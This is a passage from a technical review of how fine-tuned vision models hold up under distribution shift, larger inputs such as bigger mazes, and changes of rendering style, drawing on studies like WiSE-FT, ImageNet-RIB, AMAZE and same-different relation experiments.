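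The learning rate matters as well as the number of training steps. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so in-distribution accuracy barely reflected the difference in robustness.

### Averaging the weights

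The remedy of Wortsman and colleagues, published as WiSE-FT, needs no further training. If θ₀ holds all the pretrained weights and θ₁ all the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the large CLIP model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% on the five shifted tests. It beat the fine-tuned model on all six test sets, and also beat the pretrained model on all six.

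When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model was more confident on most shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better suited to the image. The success of averaging is more surprising when the whole network has changed, because averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a model no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

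The method requires a pretrained model that can already do the task in the same output format. It also adds a parameter, α, for the developer to tune. Choosing α by the scores on the shifted tests raised the average only from 76.9% to 77.4%, so an evaluator loses little by fixing α at 0.5 and not using those tests to choose it.

Weight averaging became a standard baseline for later methods. Onda and colleagues found that it recovered some of the skill a model had lost when fine-tuned on bird images, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased that skill.

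### ImageNet-RIB and small fine-tuning sets

Most of these experiments used ImageNet for fine-tuning. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on other, smaller datasets in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet, including re-collected photographs, sketches, cartoons and corrupted images. The evaluator fine-tunes a pretrained model on one variant and tests it on the other seven, then repeats this for each variant, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

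The robustness improvement from fine-tuning on variant i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

RIᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − A_pre⁽ʲ⁾)

Here n is the number of variants, A_pre⁽ʲ⁾ is the pretrained model's accuracy on variant j, and Aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is its accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i. The overall score, mRI, is the mean of RIᵢ over all the variants, and a negative value means that fine-tuning reduced robustness on average. The following results are for full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 only. All the models had also been trained on ImageNet itself before the benchmark began.

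| Pretraining data | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | mRI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 41.8% | 43.1% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 56.6% | 51.1% | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion | 60.4% | 22.3% | −38.1 |

The two models with the most pretraining data started highest and finished far below the model pretrained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet-21K model started nearly as high but lost much less, so a high starting point doesn't explain the drop. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so the artistic style of some variants doesn't explain it either. The size of the fine-tuning set did matter, because a LAION-2B model's accuracy under shift fell further when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned it on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet.

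Some of the remedies described above failed here. For the LAION-2B model, training the last layer first left mRI at −37.1, and weight averaging improved it only to −21.6. LoRA limited the loss to 3.6 points and linear probing to 2.0, although linear probing tended to learn the fine-tuning variant less well. The failure of the two-step method is evidence against a bad initial head as the general explanation. These models collapsed even though they started with a head already trained on ImageNet classes. Hwang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

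Some of the gains on the benchmark may come from models having been trained on the test pictures in another form, because several variants are altered copies of the same ImageNet pictures, and the sketch and rendition sets share images. Every model also followed much the same training recipe, which may have suited some better than others, though the collapse persisted at a much smaller learning rate.

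### Keeping the outputs close to the pretrained model's

Small changes in weights can cause large changes in answers. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore constrain what the model computes, an approach called function-space regularisation. For each training image xᵢ they make a randomly altered copy x̃ᵢ as a stand-in for shifted data, and they add two penalties to the usual training loss:

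- The alignment penalty, (1/N) Σ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|², grows as the fine-tuned model f departs from the pretrained model f₀ on the altered images.
- The consistency penalty, (1/N) Σ KL(f(xᵢ) ‖ f(x̃ᵢ)), grows as the fine-tuned model's predictions for an image and its altered copy move apart. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised a ViT-B/32 CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on four shifted tests from 49.8% to 45.4%. Fine-tuning with both penalties raised ImageNet accuracy to 79.0% and the shifted average to 52.2%. Either penalty alone helped less, with shifted averages of 48.5% and 51.7%, though the paper's text and table differ on which penalty produced the lower figure.

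The average rose even though accuracy fell on some test sets. With both penalties, the model scored 66.3% on ImageNet-R, down from 69.4% before fine-tuning, and 28.9% on ImageNet-A, down from 31.6%. Gains on sketches and re-collected photographs outweighed these losses. ImageNet-R accuracy stayed below the pretrained level for all four architectures that Yuan and colleagues tried.

They also tested classes absent from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, then tested it on eleven other datasets by giving it their class names. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.3% to 56.8% on RESISC45, another set of aerial scenes. With the penalties, the model scored 89.9% and 62.2% on these two datasets, and it matched or slightly exceeded the pretrained model on the other nine.

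A model that had barely changed would also pass this test. The learning rate was 300 times smaller than in the ImageNet experiments, and the tables for this test don't include accuracy on EuroSAT, so they don't show how much the model learned.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) adds resistance to adversarial attacks as a third goal. Its method, GRACE, limits changes to the features and favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. When CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet with GRACE, its average out-of-distribution accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.0%, and its accuracy improved both in distribution and under attack. Recent methods can thus avoid most of the average drop in accuracy on the ImageNet variants, at least when the fine-tuning set is as large as ImageNet.

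### Scoring the pretrained model

Evaluators can detect a loss caused by fine-tuning only if they also score the pretrained model on the same shifted tests. The fine-tuned CLIP model in the opening table scored 86.2% on ImageNet, 76.8% on the re-collected photographs of ImageNet-V2 and 79.8% on the renditions of ImageNet-R. Compared with the pretrained model, it had gained 6.3 points on ImageNet-V2 and lost 9.2 on ImageNet-R. Without the pretrained scores, ImageNet-V2 would wrongly look like the bigger problem. Each test needs its own baseline because an average can hide losses, as it did for Yuan and colleagues.

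The baseline should be a fair attempt at the task. Wortsman and colleagues note that better class names raise zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points, so poor names can hide a loss of that size from fine-tuning. Some pretrained classifiers have no outputs for the new classes. Andreassen and colleagues solved this by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. If no match exists, the evaluator can train a new last layer on the fine-tuning data and keep the rest frozen. This estimates what the pretrained features can support, although the new layer may itself do worse after a shift. In the large CLIP model, training only the last layer lowered average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 73.4% to 72.6%.

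A pretrained model is sometimes so poor at a task that fine-tuning can hardly make it worse. Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised a CLIP model's score from 15.2% to 64.1% on wildlife photographs from camera sites absent from the fine-tuning set. Similarly, if a general image editor starts out able to solve almost no mazes, tests on redrawn or photographed mazes can show only gains. To detect any losses, the evaluator has to include tasks that the editor could do before fine-tuning, such as recolouring an object or removing it from a photograph.

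## Does a skill learned on small inputs hold on larger ones?

A larger input may have more pixels, more elements to reason about, or both. Enlarging a photograph of a dog from 224 to 448 pixels across quadruples the number of pixels without changing the scene or the correct label. A ten-by-ten maze has four times as many cells as a five-by-five one, even if both images have the same number of pixels. These two changes can make a model fail for different reasons, and many tests of larger problems combine them.

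### When a bigger grid means smaller cells

If the picture stays 480 pixels wide, the cells of a three-by-three maze are 160 pixels across, those of a six-by-six maze are 80, and those of a sixteen-by-sixteen maze are 30. A model that fails on the largest maze may be unable to plan a long route or unable to see the gaps in the walls.

Smaller cells also line up differently with the patches, the squares into which many vision models cut a picture before processing it. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) isolates this effect using coloured grids in a 512×512-pixel picture and a vision encoder with 16×16-pixel patches. A 32×32 grid puts one cell in each patch, while a 48×48 grid puts one and a half cells along each side of a patch, so many cells straddle a boundary. The colours generally became harder to recover from the encoder's features as the grids became denser, but accuracy could differ substantially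 between neighbouring grid sizes. Cells that lay more fully inside one patch were easier to recover. A drop in accuracy at one maze size may therefore come from how the cells happen to line up with the patches.

Fitting a larger maze into the same image size makes its cells narrower. Keeping the cell width constant avoids this, but gives the model an unfamiliar number of pixels to process. A useful control is to keep the image size fixed, draw small mazes with the narrow cells of the large ones, and leave the rest of the image blank. If the model still solves them, narrow cells alone can't explain its failure on large mazes.

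### More pixels, same scene

Even when training and test images have the same number of pixels, the objects in them can differ in size. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) traced this to the standard way of preparing photographs. In training, the program cuts out a random region and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph and takes a 224-pixel square from the centre. If the training region's side is σ times the photograph's, an object appears in testing at about 1.15σ times its training size. σ varies between 0.28 and 1, and the size ratio averages about 0.80, so objects look about a fifth smaller in testing than in training.

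A moderately larger test picture corrects the mismatch. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it on ImageNet at other resolutions without changing its weights:

| Test resolution (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

The best test resolution is 288 pixels, close to the 280 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. Above that, a second effect lowers accuracy. Near its end, the network averages each feature over a grid of positions, 7×7 for a 224-pixel picture and 14×14 for a 448-pixel one. Averages over more positions vary less, so the last layer receives values outside the range it learned to use. Fine-tuning only the last layer and the normalisation step before the averaging raised accuracy to 79.0%, at a new best test resolution of 384 pixels.

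Vision transformers, the architecture behind CLIP's larger models and most current vision-language models, can also lose accuracy when a picture has more patches than those used in training. Each patch gathers information from the others through attention, using weights that always add up to one, so the average weight falls as patches are added. Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, tested eleven ImageNet transformers on pictures with sixteen times as many patches as in training. In one version of the test, the larger pictures were enlarged copies of the usual ones, with no new detail. Every model lost accuracy, with drops ranging from 13.8 to 56.9 points. DeiT-S, a small and widely used model, fell from 79.9% to 31.3%.

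The likely cause is that attention spreads too thinly. Suppose one important patch receives half the weight, and the other half is divided equally among the rest. If the number of other patches grows sixteenfold and their scores stay the same, the important patch's share falls from 1/2 to 1/17. Bruce counteracts this by multiplying all the attention scores by ln N / ln N₀, where N₀ and N are the numbers of tokens (patches plus a few extra slots) in training and testing. This correction, which needs no training, brought DeiT-S back up to 53.2% and helped ten of the eleven models, but the median model recovered only 23% of its lost accuracy. A different adjustment to the attention scores gained 19.6 points on the eleventh model. Neither adjustment changed what the networks had learned about the objects, so at least part of the loss comes from how they process extra patches.

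Other transformers stay accurate on much larger pictures. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), the base-sized DINOv2 model scores 82.5% on ImageNet at 252 pixels and 82.8% at 770. DINOv2 learns general features from unlabelled images. Each resolution had its own newly trained last layer, so this was an easier test than Bruce's. Pretraining probably helped too. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares related models trained with and without pictures at several scales. Only the models trained with them had features that still separated parts such as an animal's head and body as the resolution changed. That evidence is pictures of the features, not scores. Still, the evaluator should check the pretraining resolutions before calling a test a size shift.

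### From 3×3 mazes to 16×16

AMAZE, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark for image-editing models, makes inputs larger by adding cells to a maze. Its mazes range from 3×3 to 16×16 and come in four cell shapes, with 50 test mazes for each combination of size and shape. The main fine-tuned model, the open-source image editor Bagel, was trained only on 3×3 mazes.

Three scores compare the path the model draws with the correct one. Coverage is the share of the correct path's cells that the model draws. Violation is the share of the drawn path that deviates from the correct one. Pass is coverage minus violation, or zero if the result is negative, and it equals 1 only when the two paths match exactly. Bagel's pass rate rose from zero to 11.5% after fine-tuning on all four shapes. The reported pass rates appear to count only exact matches, because the fine-tuned model's average coverage of 51.0% and violation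 of 12.2% imply an average pass score of at least 38.8%.

Zhou and colleagues describe "remarkable generalization" to larger mazes and say that training on 3×3 mazes generalises to sizes up to 16×16, the largest tested. The success rates support a more modest claim. Even with five attempts at each maze, their model trained on 3×3 hexagonal mazes solved 163 of 700 hexagonal mazes (23.3%) across all fourteen sizes. If it solved every maze up to 5×5, it solved only 13 of the 550 larger ones. If it solved more of those, it missed some of the smaller ones.

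Training on 8×8 hexagonal mazes gives stronger evidence of generalisation. The best version solved 68.1% of the same 700 mazes, or 477. Only 300 of the 700 were 8×8 or smaller, so it must have solved at least 177 of the 400 larger ones, or 44%. Success on the largest mazes was close to zero. There, the model often drew the route correctly near the start and the goal but left a gap in the middle. Suppose the correct path has 30 cells and the model draws 13 from each end. Coverage is 87% and violation is zero, but the route doesn't connect the start to the goal. Coverage and violation mostly measure whether a model respects nearby walls, so an evaluator needs exact match to test whether it can plan a whole route.

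The clearest results by maze size come from VFScale, a separate maze collection. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the original Bagel on VFScale mazes of 4×4 to 6×6 cells and allowed it one attempt at each test maze. It solved 93% of mazes at 6×6, 99% at 8×8, 93% at 10×10, 54% at 12×12 and 36% at 15×15. A 15×15 maze has more than six times as many cells as the largest training maze, so the model had clearly learned something that applies beyond the training sizes, although its success rate at 15×15 was only 39% of its 6×6 rate.

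The other AMAZE task is a puzzle in which the model places one queen in each row, column and coloured region of a board, with no two queens touching. After training on 4×4 boards, Bagel solved every new 4×4 board but failed to generalise to larger ones. The test has equal numbers of puzzles at seven board sizes, so its overall pass rate of 14.29%, or one-seventh, is consistent with solving all the 4×4 boards and none of the larger ones.

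Zhou and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, which would be easy with so few possible answers. Only two arrangements of four queens satisfy the rules for rows, columns and touching, and they are mirror images of each other. The model could memorise both and use the coloured regions only to choose between them. A 7×7 board has 646 such arrangements, and training on boards of that size produced some generalisation. When the training problems are very small, a model may get a perfect in-distribution score without learning the rule, so evaluators should count the possible answers before treating failure on larger problems as surprising.

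### Transfer between cell shapes

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether path-finding transfers from one cell shape to another. Fine-tuning on hexagons transferred best. The table shows success across all sizes, again with up to five attempts, for two models trained on the same 3×3 hexagonal mazes. One draws the whole solution in a single edit, and the other generates a new picture for every move.

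| Test mazes | Single edit | One picture per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal (training shape) | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| Triangular | 40.1% | 5.7% |
| Square | 30.0% | 5.7% |
| Circular | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The single-edit model was trained on hexagonal mazes but did better on triangular and square ones, probably because those are easier at the same nominal size. Comparing one model's scores across shapes is therefore unreliable. Comparing different models on the same shape is fairer, and the hexagon-trained model did better on triangles and squares than models trained on those shapes.

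Zhou and colleagues suggest that hexagonal mazes teach a wider set of moves that includes those used in triangular and square mazes. This explanation fits triangles, whose sides face the same six directions as a hexagon's if the grids are rotated to match. It fits squares less well, because hexagonal directions are 60 degrees apart, so no two of them form the right angle that every turn in a square maze requires. The model must have learned something more general than a list of directions, such as staying between walls.

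The model that draws one picture per move lost nearly all its ability on new shapes. It draws about 30 to 40 pictures per solution, and each becomes the input for the next, so mistakes build up. If each move had a 95% chance of being right, all 30 moves in a run would be right only 21% of the time. A small loss of accuracy per move on a new shape, or a longer route in a larger maze, can therefore look like a complete failure to generalise.

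### Maze size and path length

In most size tests, maze size and path length increase together, but *Thinking in Frames* varies them separately. It fine-tuned Wan 2.2, an open video generator, on 4,000 mazes from 3×3 to 6×6 with routes of 2 to 12 steps. The model generates a video of an icon travelling to the goal, and exact match requires the whole route to be correct.

With icons it had not seen in training, the model reached 92% exact match on 7×7 mazes and 78% on 8×8. With familiar icons the figures were 90% and 80%. In these tests the mazes were larger but the routes still had at most 12 steps. The results for familiar icons show what happened when the routes grew as well:

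| Maze size | Routes of 2–12 steps | Routes of 13–18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 98% | 44% |
| 6×6 | 92% | 42% |
| 7×7 | 90% | 40% |
| 8×8 | 80% | 32% |

Scores fell by 10 to 12 points when mazes grew from 6×6 to 8×8. They fell by about 50 points when routes went from short to long, at every maze size, including sizes the model had trained on. An evaluator who tested only 8×8 mazes with long routes would see a fall from 96% in distribution to 32% and might blame maze size, when most of the fall came from route length. The smaller effect of maze size may be partly due to cell width. The video frames were always 480 by 832 pixels, so cells could be at most 80 pixels wide in a 6×6 maze and 60 in an 8×8 one.

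Other models did much worse on the same larger mazes. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model fine-tuned to write the moves as text, fell from 58% in distribution to 19% on 8×8 mazes with short routes. A model that generates a still picture for each step fell from 74% to 4%.

In *Thinking in Frames*, giving the video model more frames improved its results on both larger mazes and longer routes. Performance rose steadily from 61 to 121 frames. At 141 frames, results on long routes fell but stayed above those for the 81 frames used in training. The paper attributes this limit to the model's difficulty in representing positions in a video much longer than its training videos. It treats the extra frames as time to reason, like the longer chains of thought that improve language models' results. In a few long videos, the icon went the wrong way, stopped and turned back, which no training video had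 shown.

The icon's speed may be a simpler explanation for some of the gain. In training, a 12-step route filled 81 frames, or 6.75 frames per step. An 18-step route in 81 frames allows only 4.5 per step, so the icon has to move faster than in any training video. With 121 frames it gets 6.7 per step, almost exactly the fastest speed in training, so the extra frames may help by making the movement familiar again. Speed can't explain all of the gain, since more frames also helped on larger mazes with routes of ordinary length. Still, the 81-frame scores understate what the model can plan, and a size test should give the model enough room for a longer answer. On tangram puzzles, where the number of pieces is fixed, more frames brought no significant gain.

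### The form of the answer

How a model writes its reasoning also affects how well it copes with new sizes. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mazes in four formats:

- a description in words, with moves such as "north" and "east"
- a description that gives the pixel coordinates of each cell visited
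- a description interleaved with pictures on which the model has drawn its path so far
- the path alone, as a list of cells

Each version learned first from 8,000 worked examples, then from reinforcement learning on further mazes. All four eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training sizes, 4×4 to 6×6. Compared with using words alone, drawing on the picture roughly halved the reinforcement-learning steps needed but did not raise final accuracy on unseen 7×7 mazes. The path-only version learned fastest.

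Du and colleagues then compared the path-only and drawing versions on two harder size tests. In the first, they trained only on 6×6 mazes and tested on 7×7 mazes. In the second, the worked examples were 4×4 to 6×6, the reinforcement-learning mazes were 7×7 to 9×9, and the test mazes were 10×10. The path-only version did better in both. The researchers suggest that it had learned local rules that work at any size, such as following corridors and backing out of dead ends, while the drawing version had come to depend on particular layouts. They measured only accuracy, so this explanation is a guess. In both tests, the test mazes were also only one cell larger per side than the largest training mazes, a much smaller step than from 3×3 to 16×16.

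The evidence does not yet show that shorter answers always generalise better. In *Thinking in Frames*, writing out the reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's exact match on 6×6 mazes from 30% to 50%, but hardly changed it for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Those models had no reinforcement learning, and 6×6 was a training size. An evaluator comparing two models on larger mazes should at least make them answer in the same format, or the result may reflect the format more than the model.

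### Networks that solve huge mazes and fail on small ones

Some small specialised networks extrapolate to larger inputs far better than any model described so far. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied two of them in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Earlier researchers had trained both from scratch on 50,000 mazes. Both networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on a larger maze. DT-Net repeats the block a chosen number of times, and PI-Net is designed to repeat it until its internal state settles.

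The training mazes were 9×9 counting the walls between cells, or 5×5 cells. Larger mazes have larger pictures, so the cells stay the same size. With 3,000 rounds, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99, or 50×50 cells. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but declined above 59×59.

Knutson and colleagues then changed two properties that had been the same in every training maze. One was the start position, which had always been a dead end, with only one way out. When they allowed the start to be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The networks failed more often when the starting cell had more ways out. Running the networks for longer didn't help, and the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew.

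The training mazes also had no loops, so only one route joined the start to the goal. Opening some walls at random created loops and alternative routes, and accuracy fell rapidly even though the scoring accepted any shortest route. Extra rounds again made no difference.

DT-Net's mistakes suggest that it solves mazes by something like dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, until none are left. In a maze without loops, only the route from start to goal remains. But the cells of a loop never become dead ends, so the method leaves them in the answer, as DT-Net did. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

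DT-Net's behaviour doesn't fully match dead-end filling, which works from any starting position as long as the maze has no loops. DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the 9×9 mazes in which the start could be anywhere, so Knutson and colleagues say that it has only approximately learned the method.

They also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Opening each wall with a probability of 1% greatly improved DT-Net's average accuracy across test mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops. A 9×9 maze has 5×5 cells and, without loops, 16 internal walls, so about 15% of these training mazes would contain a loop. But as the researchers added more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify. The loop-free training set had given perfect results on larger mazes partly because it was narrow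 enough for a simple method to work.

### Properties that stay fixed as the maze grows

A program that generates mazes has many settings, and a size test usually changes only the size. In Knutson and colleagues' first test, the larger mazes still had no loops and still started at a dead end. DT-Net relied on both properties, but a perfect score at every size couldn't reveal this because the test never varied them.

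Loops matter especially because in a maze without them, any route to the goal that doesn't double back is the shortest. A model can therefore score 100% without ever comparing two routes, and making the maze larger doesn't test whether it can. A larger maze can also keep subtler regularities of the training set. The training mazes came from randomised depth-first search, which tends to carve long, winding corridors with few side branches. If the larger test mazes come from the same algorithm, the model never has to deal with frequent junctions.

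The evaluator can find such properties by listing the program's settings and changing them one at a time, starting at the training size. Small mazes are quick to generate and run, and using them avoids confusing a property's effect with that of cell width, resolution or path length. DT-Net already had trouble with the starting position at 9×9. Properties that the model handles at the training size also need testing on larger mazes, because the networks trained with loops became better at one kind of shift and worse at the other.

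## What does a change of rendering style test?

A change of rendering style tests whether a model depends on the look of its training images. It changes the colour, texture, line or medium but not the content or correct answer. If the score falls and nothing else has changed, the model was relying on some part of the appearance that doesn't determine the answer. A size test can't show this, because a large maze from the program that made the training mazes has the same even black walls and white corridors as a small one.

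*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) describes such a fall in a vision-language model that reads documents as images of their text. When the font, spacing and layout changed but the wording stayed the same, the model's score for finding information in the text dropped from 83.7 to 60.1.

Passing the test shows that the model didn't need the feature that changed, but not what it used instead. *Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) tested a model that generates a colour video from its first frame and a depth video, in which shades of grey represent distance. Recolouring the depth video with two unfamiliar colour schemes hardly changed the error. The model may have read distances from the new colours, or it may have followed the outlines of objects, which recolouring doesn't change.

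### Keeping the target cue visible

A drop in accuracy after a style change suggests reliance on appearance only if the new style leaves the target cue visible. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), models answered questions presented either as plain text or as pictures of text. Very small type and a brush-style font widened the accuracy gap between the two formats for most models, which suggests that the letters were hard to recognise. Cleaner rendering narrowed the gap for many models, but several still did much worse on pictures, so poor legibility didn't fully explain the gap.

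The evaluator can check whether the evidence is still visible by asking people the same questions about the original and restyled pictures. If people's accuracy also falls, the new style has probably hidden some of the evidence. *Generalization of CNNs on Relational Reasoning with Bar Charts* (2025) makes this kind of comparison by having networks and people judge the same altered charts.

The new version also shouldn't make the problem easier or harder. *ComplexityWorld* (2026) presents 60 problems in three visual forms each. A map-colouring problem, for example, appears as territories with borders, as a network of conflicts and as a board showing which territories touch. Two models did significantly better with the third form than with either of the others. Models also solved far fewer problems in all three forms than in the best one. But the forms organise the information differently,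 so these results reflect more than a change of appearance.

Testing a model on one rendering style doesn't show how it will perform on others. *SAVER* (2025) measured how often captions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. GPT-4o's score on one such measure, where lower is better, was 0.7 for original images, 2.4 for graffiti versions and 6.2 for cartoon versions.

### The same-different study

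In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to judge whether two objects on a white background are the same. The rule should apply to objects of any appearance, but earlier networks had often learned it for one kind of shape and failed on others.

The researchers used four kinds of object:

- squiggles, which are random closed outlines
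- handwritten characters
- shapes with colour and texture
- photographs of real objects

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 6,400 pictures of one kind, half of them "same" and half "different", then tested it on unseen objects of all four kinds. "Same" meant identical pixel for pixel. The original squiggles had one-pixel lines that were very hard to see at the size used, so they thickened the lines to three pixels.

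The best model was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP. The table gives its median accuracy over five training runs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

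All four versions of the model were nearly perfect on new objects of the kind they had trained on, but only the one trained on squiggles did well on every kind. Models trained on shapes did well on photographs, and models trained on photographs did well on shapes, but both scored at chance on squiggles. A model can easily match two objects by their colour and texture, but squiggles have only an outline to compare.

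Another experiment supports this explanation. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP transformer to compare squares of random noise. It scored about 97% on shapes and photographs but 50% on squiggles. Comparing one small patch is often enough for textured objects, but not for squiggles, which are mostly empty space. A model can therefore pass a test on a new style without comparing whole objects if that style also has texture.

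These tests change the objects as well as the style. A narrower test removed the colour from the shapes, then the texture too. The accuracy of a transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes fell from 92.9% to 66.2% without colour, and to 62.6% without colour or texture. The CLIP transformer stayed above 98%. But it still depended on colour and texture when they were available, answering "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in both but differed in shape.

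### CLIP pretraining and the choice of fine-tuning set

Only models with CLIP pretraining did better when fine-tuned on squiggles than on photographs. The next table compares the two fine-tuning sets for each architecture and type of pretraining. Its last two columns show accuracy averaged over the three kinds of object absent from fine-tuning.

| Model and pretraining | Squiggle-trained, new squiggles | Squiggle-trained, other kinds | Photograph-trained, other kinds |
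|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 49.8% | 49.2% | 68.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 51.7% | 52.2% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.8% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 95.4% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 97.7% | 83.9% | 67.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 99.6% | 97.8% | 72.6% |

The two pretrained transformers scored similarly on new squiggles, at 95.4% and 99.6%. On the other kinds of object, the ImageNet version kept 25% of its above-chance score and the CLIP version kept 96%. Switching from ImageNet to CLIP pretraining added 36.5 points for squiggle-trained transformers, while switching the CLIP transformer's fine-tuning set from photographs to squiggles added 25.2.

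CLIP pretraining alone wasn't enough for the rule to transfer, and the whole network had to be fine-tuned. With the CLIP transformer's features fixed and only a last layer trained on squiggles, the model scored 81.9% on new squiggles but averaged 53.2% on the other kinds. This differs from the tests where linear probing was more robust.

The researchers suggest that CLIP helped because its training set was larger and more varied, or because its captions contain phrases such as "two of". *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that DINOv2 also reached at least 97% on held-out images after fine-tuning. DINOv2 trains without captions, so this result makes the captions a less likely explanation.

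The medians also don't show that one of the five squiggle-trained CLIP transformers did much worse than the others on all three unfamiliar kinds of object, although the runs differed only in the order of the training examples.

### Thresholds and mirror images

Some of the low scores came from a badly placed threshold between "same" and "different". The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random "same" picture a higher "same" score than a random "different" one, so guessing gives 0.5. The photograph-trained CLIP transformer had only 68.0% accuracy on characters, but its AUC was 0.93, so it ranked most pictures correctly and its threshold was wrong for the new style. On squiggles its AUC was 0.63, so a better threshold would have helped much less.

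Tartaglini and colleagues also tested the squiggle-trained CLIP transformer on shape sets from an earlier study. It was nearly perfect on most of them, but in one set, where the "different" objects were mirror images of each other, it classified every pair as "same". When the researchers made their own "different" pairs from mirror images, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs. Pretraining often includes mirrored copies of images, which may have made the model ignore reflection. The failure had little to do with style, because the model was applying a different definition of "same" from the one in the answer key.

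### From flat pictures to rendered scenes

Because "same" objects matched exactly in every pixel, a model could have learned to compare pixels. The researchers therefore built a test in which pixel matching would fail. They used 3D software to render pairs of objects on a table, each turned to a random angle. Two copies of a rubber duck could differ in lighting, visible side and apparent size.

Without further training, the CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80% to 90% on these scenes. ImageNet transformers trained on shapes or photographs had some success. The other models failed to generalise consistently, including the CLIP version of ResNet-50, which had often done well on flat pictures.

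The scenes look realistic but aren't photographs, so they have no sensor noise, compression or clutter unless someone adds it. The 1,024 images come from only 16 objects in 32 pairings, so they aren't independent.

### Later tests of sameness

The models in the 2023 study are now small and old. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) have since shown, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, that a network can learn the relation without pretraining. They used meta-learning to train a network with six convolutional layers on nine types of shape and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each type. It scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten held-out types. With ordinary training on the same data, such networks had scored close to chance even on the types they were trained on.

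Their method, meta-learning, looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each new type quickly. The network trains on four to ten labelled examples before it is tested, which makes the test easier than one with no further training. *Mind the GAP* (2024) instead changed the architecture, so that the network processes an image as a series of glimpses. This network performed consistently on 13 unfamiliar kinds of shape, with slightly lower accuracy on straight lines and rectangles.

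In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the question in vision-language models. The models had to match a marked shape in one picture to one of four shapes in another, so guessing would score 25%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-2B did very well on shapes with familiar names, such as stars, but scored only 29% on squiggles. The researchers argue that it was matching names instead of comparing the shapes visually. Teaching it an everyday word for each squiggle raised its accuracy to 86%, which supports their explanation.

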